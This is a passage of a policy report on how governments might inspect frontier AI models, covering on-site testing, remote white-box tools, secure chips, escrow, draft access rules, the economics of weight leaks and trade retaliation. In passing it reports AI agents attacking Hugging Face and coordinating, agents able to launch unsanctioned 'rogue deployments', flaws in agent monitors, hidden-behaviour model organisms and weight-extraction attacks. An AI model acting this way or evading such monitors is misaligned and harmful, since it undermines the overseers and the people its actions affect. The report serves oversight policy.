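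METR has obtained some of that access in other projects. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information on how they used and monitored those models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Tests of released models alone could not have supported that finding. According to METR's list of its work, its employees also spent three weeks inside Anthropic and three inside OpenAI, where they found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents.

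Documents and interviews also matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. During an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Testing through an API would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

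### When an API was enough

Access to a model's internals does not always help. *AuditBench* (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviours with different tools. The investigator did best with tools that had a second model write many varied prompts, and worse with tools that looked inside the model.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain why. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. An AI investigator had 15 turns to find each model's bias and could use two of them on a tool that examined the model's internals. Its success through questions alone had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the model discussed the bias, so questions work less well on a model that won't discuss it. The paper also cites evidence that a tool can produce useful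 information and the investigator can still fail to find the answer.

These results weaken the case for routinely demanding white-box access. They are less reassuring about a backdoor planted by a skilled adversary, because the researchers chose the behaviours and lacked a state's resources to hide them. Human experts might also make better use of the internal tools than an AI agent with a small budget.

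For a modest update, a short evaluation may be enough. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. But that conclusion also depended on the model's design and training incentives not having changed in worrying ways, which a tester can't learn from the model's answers. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has also evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help. Those models' weights were public, so METR did not have to ask for access.

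Tests from outside can also show that access to a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful. In September 2026 researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 37 sets of tasks to see what it could do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a result in line with an estimate by Britain's institute that the model could do mathematics that takes a human about 30 minutes. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach that level at the end of the decade. As models do more without visible reasoning, evaluators learn less from reading it, which strengthens the case for examining the internals.

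### How can the developer keep the weights?

Developers can give officials deep access in several ways while keeping control of the weights. Escrow is different because a copy leaves the developer, though the government does not hold it.

| Arrangement | What it can prove | Cost or slowdown | Readiness | Whom the government must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | How the model behaves in the inspectors' tests, and what the records contain | About $400,000 of computing in one six-day case | In use | The developer, to provide the right model and complete records |
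| Remote white-box tools | What happens inside the model during a test | No published figure for a closed frontier model | In use for open models | The developer, which runs the interface |
| Secure hardware | That an agreed test ran on a particular file | Under 7% for most queries on one chip | Demonstrated on a small scale | The chip's maker and whoever has the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular answer came from a particular file | Up to 15 minutes per run for a model with 13 billion weights | Research | Whoever identified the file; nobody for the calculation |
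| Escrow with a third party | That a usable copy exists outside the company | Storage, security and periodic checks | Routine for ordinary software | The escrow agent |

#### Testing on the premises

The best-documented case of outsiders working inside a developer is the investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work.

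OpenAI and the investigators first agreed on seven questions and a two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 records of agents at work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. They substantially revised their findings each time. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, but it was part of an agent's name. The first set of records reflects what the company thought was relevant, so an inspector needs the right to return and ask for more.

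The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. There was so much text that the team had to rely on AI agents to read it, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. OpenAI's filters interfered with the work until the company supplied a version of the model without them. METR found that its AI assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. A government should ask to use another developer's model for such work, though the company may object to its records reaching a rival's system.

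OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR admitted it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A fuller inquiry would take weeks or months and require the ability to run every model involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

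Most of these limits came from the terms of the visit, and much better terms would not have required the weights to leave OpenAI. A regulator with legal powers can insist on more questions and more time, but it still can't be sure that the model it is testing is the one customers use.

#### Remote white-box tools

Inspectors can study a model's internals remotely by sending the developer's server a request that names a part of the network and what they want to read or change there. The server runs the model with any requested change and returns the values, while the weights stay on the server. American researchers already study large open models this way through a shared service called the National Deep Inference Fabric, so the method is practical. The developer of a closed model would have to build a similar interface for its own systems and assign staff to maintain it.

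The main danger is that someone could reconstruct part of the model from answers about its internals. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models through the ordinary API for less than $20. A developer can limit this by capping how much data leaves the server and watching for systematic extraction. It can also cancel a stolen account. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, but METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

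The government has to trust that the values come from the real model. A dishonest developer could connect the interface to a different model, and remote inspectors would find this harder to notice than inspectors in the building.

#### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't normally read. A test would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts its weights and the government encrypts its test questions. Both load them onto the machine.
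2. The chip computes a hash, or fingerprint, of everything it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against what it agreed to. If it matches, each side releases the key to its own material.
4. The test runs inside the sealed area, and only the agreed results come out.

The government learns the result of its test and the fingerprint of the file it ran on, without receiving the weights or showing the developer the questions. This would avoid much of the dispute in Europe over whether a company may log what officials do. The developer has to check that the test program can't leak the weights, but it can also limit the size of the output. One megabyte of results can carry at most a millionth of a one-terabyte model.

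Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2024 on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and found that it stayed below 7% for most typical queries to a language model. They used a single chip, but a frontier model needs several working together. In the same year OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, demonstrated a joint test with Anthropic and Britain's institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. Charnock and colleagues note that this kind of system still required all parties to be online at the same time. The system also suits tests that officials have written in advance better than an open-ended search, because both sides have to approve each new program.

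Sealed chips are not perfectly secure. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can extract secret keys and forge the signatures. A developer that holds the machine could therefore forge results, while a government that holds it could take the weights. A guarded data centre run by a third party would reduce both risks. Some governments would also hesitate to rely on a key that belongs to an American chip company.

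#### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

An inspection is worth little if the public then uses a different model, so the developer has to show that its public service runs the file whose fingerprint the inspectors recorded.

Secure hardware can also do this, by having the servers that answer customers report a signed fingerprint of the model they have loaded. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones, already uses a similar check on software. A phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run a version Apple has published for inspection. A developer would have to run its whole service on suitable chips, and the fingerprint should also cover the filters and instructions, since these affect the answers.

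A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, which anyone can check without trusting a chip or seeing the secret numbers in the calculation. The developer would attach one to an answer to prove that the answer came from the weights with the recorded fingerprint. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one run of a model that used a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. A regulator could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, but the developer could not provide them for every customer. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

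Officials can also run a cheaper, statistical check. During the inspection, they record many answers to the same questions. They later send those questions to the public service and test whether the two sets of answers follow the same pattern, allowing for small random differences between answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers did not match those from the weights Meta had published. The method works today, but it can miss a small change, and a developer that recognised the officials' account could send its questions to the approved model.

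#### Escrow

Escrow, in which a third party holds the copy, gives a government continuity of service but very little information about safety. Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades, and escrow agents commonly offer to check that a deposit is complete by building a working program from it. The equivalent check for a model would be to run it on a few questions and compare the answers with the developer's.

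The developer can encrypt the deposit and divide the key among itself, the government and the agent, so that any two of them can open it together. A thief who stole only the file would gain nothing. Inspectors should watch the encryption and record the fingerprint, because nobody can tell whether an encrypted file contains a frontier model or random numbers without decrypting it. Once two holders open the deposit, though, the agent or the government has a full copy and faces the same risks of theft as any other custodian. The developer also has to trust that the other two will not combine their shares of the key without good reason.

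### Could one evaluation serve several governments?

If 20 governments each examined every new model for 20 working days, a developer could hardly release anything on time. The governments could instead appoint one body to do the deep tests, so that only one group of outsiders would see the model's internals. They would first agree on the questions and the minimum access. The body would then test the model on the developer's machines, record the model's fingerprint and send each government the findings. Each government would decide for itself whether the model could go on sale. Officials could add a few tests of their own through an API, for example in their national language.

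The United States and Britain came close to this in December 2024, when their institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. But their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes each institute's methods and results separately for tests of software and AI development. The two governments shared access and a publication more than they relied on each other's judgment.

Medical device regulation offers a closer model. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditor inspects a manufacturer once, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report while applying their own laws and making their own decisions. Computer security has a larger scheme, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, in which more than 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls. Since 2014 they have generally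 done so only for the more basic levels of testing, so governments evidently prefer to do the deepest checks themselves. China and Russia are not members.

A shared evaluator would need to keep each company's secrets from its rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who examine several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies, but a government would have to accept conclusions whose evidence it might never see.

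A government that suspects a foreign supplier of planting a backdoor would not accept an evaluator that works under the supplier's home government, and the June 2026 order showed that Washington could cut off even the British institute's foreign staff. An evaluator that depends on developers' invitations may also hold back criticism. METR acknowledged that it left some unflattering claims out of its pilot with four developers, partly to preserve good relations. It said these were claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its assessment. Governments could make the evaluator less dependent on the companies by funding it and using their legal powers to guarantee its access.

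Other objections would remain even if everyone trusted the evaluator. Chinese officials test whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, and no foreign body could certify that for them. A country that always relies on someone else's results will also never train its own experts, and may be unable to judge those results. Governments can more easily share evidence about whether a model can help build a weapon than a decision about whether to allow the model.

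## How could a state write an access condition, and when would companies comply?

Governments that share an evaluator still have to write their own rules on who may sell a model. The wording of those rules determines how much a developer risks by complying, and so whether it stays in the market.

### The drafting choices

Existing rules mostly determine which models they cover by how much computing was used to train them. A computing threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. A safety regulator also needs the power to lower it. For a state worried about losing a service, training computing is the wrong test, because a hospital may depend on a small, old model.

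A regulator can reasonably ask every developer for test results before launch, but deeper access should require a reason, such as an unexplained result or a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to weights as such an incident. A stated reason also helps if the government has to show a trade partner that its examination is "specific".

The reason for demanding access should limit what officials can ask for. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate covers whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", and the programme's tasks include drawing up options for "potential nationalization". A purpose that broad could justify almost any request. A better rule would make officials state a question and explain why less intrusive access could not answer it. Under that rule, officials with safety questions would nearly always test the model on the developer's machines.

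A rule on who may see a company's confidential material has to cover more people than the inspectors. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, a company accused of breaking the AI Act can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted case file, which may include competitors' documents. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. An expert who joins the accused company or a competitor within three years has to tell the Commission but may take the job. A safer rule would keep weights and hazardous test results out of the case file.

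Few access rules specify who pays for a leak. The EU treaties make the Union liable for damage its institutions cause, but a company would have to prove that the leak came from the Commission. If each custodian's copy had tiny differences in its weights, investigators might be able to trace a leaked file to its source, though a careful thief could obscure those differences. A promise of compensation also gives the finance ministry a reason to care about the regulator's security, but the promise is worth little if the state could not afford to pay.

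Whether access goes ahead during an appeal should depend on whether it can be reversed. A court can let API testing continue while it considers a complaint, because the developer can close the account if it wins. An order to hand over a copy of the weights or source code should wait for the judgment.

A rational company will comply only if refusing would hurt it more than complying. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would not persuade a large developer, but the penalty of $1 million a day in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might. A sales ban is a stronger penalty, but it also hurts customers, who need time to switch.

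### Two model conditions

A safety regulator could use the following text:

1. This rule covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model that the regulator shows to be similarly capable.
2. Before selling a covered model, the provider must give the regulator its evaluation results.
3. If the results or an incident raise a serious question about danger to life or essential services, the regulator may order a test. The order must state the question and explain why less intrusive access would not answer it.
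4. The provider keeps every copy of the weights, and the test runs on its equipment. It may not read the regulator's questions. An independent body keeps a sealed record of the access.
5. The state compensates the provider if its staff or experts leak what they learn.
6. The provider may appeal within 14 days. A court may suspend the order, but the regulator may delay the launch in the meantime.
7. If the provider still refuses, the regulator may fine it and stop sales. Existing customers have 90 days to switch unless the danger is immediate.

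A state that wants continued service needs different terms:

1. These terms apply to contracts for models that run the public services listed here.
2. Before service begins, the provider must deposit the encrypted weights, serving code, filters and instructions with an escrow agent that both sides accept. It must renew the deposit whenever the services adopt a new version.
3. The provider, the agent and the state each hold a share of the key. Any two of them can open the deposit.
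4. They may open it only if the provider becomes insolvent or stops the service for more than 72 hours, and an arbitrator confirms this. Unpaid bills and emergency safety repairs do not count.
5. The state may run the copy only for the listed services, for at most 12 months. It may not retrain the copy or pass it on.
6. The agent tests the deposit twice a year on computers able to run the services.
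7. The state pays for storage and for losses from a leak by the agent or its own staff.
8. A provider that refuses loses the contract but may sell to everyone else.

A regulator concerned about dangerous models only needs to inspect them, but a state that wants to protect services that rely on a model needs a copy it can run without the company's help. The penalties differ because a dangerous model threatens everyone, while a company's failure to deposit a copy affects only those services.

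Trade law is another reason to write the deposit into a purchase contract rather than a licence, because the CPTPP, the USMCA and half of the ART clauses exclude government procurement.

The deposit terms work best against insolvency or a commercial withdrawal. They protect less well against a cut-off ordered by the developer's home government, which could forbid the developer to export the weights at all.

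Many governments need less than a deposit. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three risks for countries that buy AI from abroad. If prices rise, a country needs to be able to switch suppliers. If a supplier rations its computing power, it helps to have contracts with several providers in different places. Only a complete cut-off calls for a secure domestic system and a fallback model, and Leicht would reserve such a system for uses that affect national security.

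### What would a copy cost the company?

A company that thinks only about money will hand over a copy if the profit from staying in the market exceeds the expected loss from a leak, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by its cost. Suppose a leak would cost $10 billion and each custodian again has a 2% chance of a breach every year. The developer is the first custodian, and its expected loss over five years is $0.96 billion even if no government asks for a copy. The first government copy adds $0.87 billion, and the tenth custodian adds about $0.39 billion.

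AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 at $47 billion. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates a gross margin of about 44%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. At that revenue and margin, gross profit would total about $103 billion over five years. The last column of the table shows the share of Anthropic's revenue that a market would have to provide to cover the expected loss.

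| Copies that governments hold | Added chance of a leak | Added expected loss | Break-even share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 8.7 points | $0.87 billion | 0.8% |
| The fifth | 5.8 points | $0.58 billion | 0.6% |
| The ninth (tenth custodian) | 3.9 points | $0.39 billion | 0.4% |
| All nine together | 54 points | $5.40 billion | 5.2% |

Each additional copy adds less to a company's expected loss because the weights are more likely to have leaked already. The order of demands therefore affects whether the company complies: it would refuse a demand from a country worth $0.5 billion in profit if that country asked first, but would accept it if six other governments already had copies.

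The first refusal matters most because it keeps that sequence from starting. If giving one government a copy led eight others to demand and get one, the first agreement would cost $5.4 billion in total. Complying would then be worthwhile only in a market that supplies more than about 5% of the company's revenue. A developer may therefore refuse a small country's demand, even if it loses money by refusing, to discourage other governments from asking.

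This simple model assumes that a company can lose its secret only once, but if governments receive every new release, a later breach can expose a different AI model. If each breach costs $10 billion, every custodian adds $1 billion, so later copies are no cheaper than the first. The result also depends heavily on the assumed loss, which is only about 1% of the $965 billion valuation that PitchBook discusses. If a leak destroyed a tenth of the company's value, the first government copy would cost $8.4 billion.

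The profit from a market is uncertain too. A company short of chips can sell the same computing power elsewhere, so it may lose little by leaving a country. The model also leaves out the harm a leak might do to others, so a company could rationally hand over a copy even when the public would be better off if it refused.

### What have companies done?

The best-known market withdrawals show how companies weigh access to a market against the burden of complying with a rule. They did not follow demands for model weights, so they don't show how companies would judge the risk of a leak.

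At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The model predicts this result because the changes were cheap and OpenAI could use them elsewhere.

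In the European Union, companies have more often delayed or removed features than left the market. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after the American launch, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded developers based in the EU from the versions that could read images. Google said in July 2026 that the DMA forces it to strip real-time features from its search engine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Google still offers the search engine there. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, so it may not have caused all of these delays and restrictions.

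OpenAI and Anthropic's absence from China fits the model poorly, because a Chinese demand for weights didn't cause it. Both companies cite security, and China's rules would also make a public launch difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company may therefore refuse profitable customers even when nobody has asked for its weights.

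### Can smaller states set terms?

The argument against strict access conditions is that suppliers can leave, and the country's own businesses then fall behind. After a 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could stay in Canada by dropping only the part of its service that the law covered. An AI developer could similarly withhold only its strongest model.

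In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it unrealistic for safety advocates in middle powers to pursue leverage. He concedes that these countries' laws formally regulate market entry, not development abroad. But regulating market entry can be enough for a safety regulator, which only needs to influence what reaches its own citizens.

A regulator can also lower the company's expected loss through good security. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, on the dispute over Claude Mythos. He said Anthropic may have wanted to minimise the risk of leaks, and he called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" while Britain's institute had a proven record. A small country with an excellent security record may therefore be more likely to get access than a larger country without one.

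A country that has another supplier can risk losing the first. After the June order against Anthropic, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. ORF Middle East points to the open-weight models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026. A state that wants continued service can download such a model instead of negotiating a deposit. But Leicht told Axios that no country comes close to the United States in building data centres, so these alternatives would not fully replace American suppliers.

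#### Joint demands

Several countries acting together can make compliance worthwhile for a company if they accept a single shared custodian instead of each demanding a separate copy. Suppose five countries each account for 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, which yields about $0.31 billion in profit per country over five years. The company would refuse any one of them alone, because the expected loss from a first government copy is $0.87 billion. It would also refuse to provide five separate copies, because the expected loss would be $3.58 billion and the combined profit only $1.55 billion. With a shared custodian, the expected loss would be $0.87 billion, so the company would gain by agreeing.

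Coalitions are hard to hold together because a company can offer one member early access in exchange for dropping its demand. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries could pool their purchasing power around an alternative to American and Chinese systems, but warns that Washington might respond by making separate deals with them. Washington already has some means of doing so, since Malaysia and Cambodia have agreed to consult the United States before signing digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential American interests (Giardini, 2025, *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*). The EU is in a stronger position because its members have already agreed to one law and one enforcer.

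Other countries could build a model together. AMC Insights (2026) argues that a multinational partnership would guarantee its members access and give them influence over training. That would make deposits unnecessary, but it would be expensive. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. It recommends that smaller powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. Countries could apply this advice by setting a joint access condition for hospitals or power grids, which suppliers could accept without changing their whole business. Chatham House describes the opposite choice, in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. The country's continued access would then depend on the superpower's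 promise, and it would have little left to bargain with if the superpower broke that promise.

### Retaliation by the home government

A host government also has to consider how the developer's home government might respond. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among them, in response to EU digital rules, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American digital services (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). On 24 July, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million under the DMA, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation.

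These disputes concerned taxes and competition, not access to AI models. But CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* notes that Washington often treats the AI Act as part of the same package. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) argues for a trade investigation of the DMA if talks fail. USTR (2026) justified the tariffs proposed in November 2026 on a different basis, excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies.

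Pressure seems to work better on smaller economies. Giardini reports that in 2025 Canada and India dropped digital taxes and Pakistan suspended one. New restrictions on cross-border data flows fell by about a quarter in the eight months after a February 2025 White House memorandum on foreign digital rules, though Giardini does not claim that the memorandum caused the fall. The EU reportedly delayed several fines on American companies, but it eventually imposed them. An extra 10% tariff on a country that sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States would mean up to $2 billion a year in duties if sales held steady. That could easily exceed what the country gains from holding a copy of a model.

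An access condition gives Washington less to object to if it is narrow, applies equally to American, Chinese and local developers, and leaves the weights with the company. Washington could still retaliate, because Section 301 also covers policies that the United States considers "unreasonable". But American officials would find it awkward to call a safety test unreasonable when CAISI asks the same companies for similar access, even if CAISI cannot compel them to grant it.
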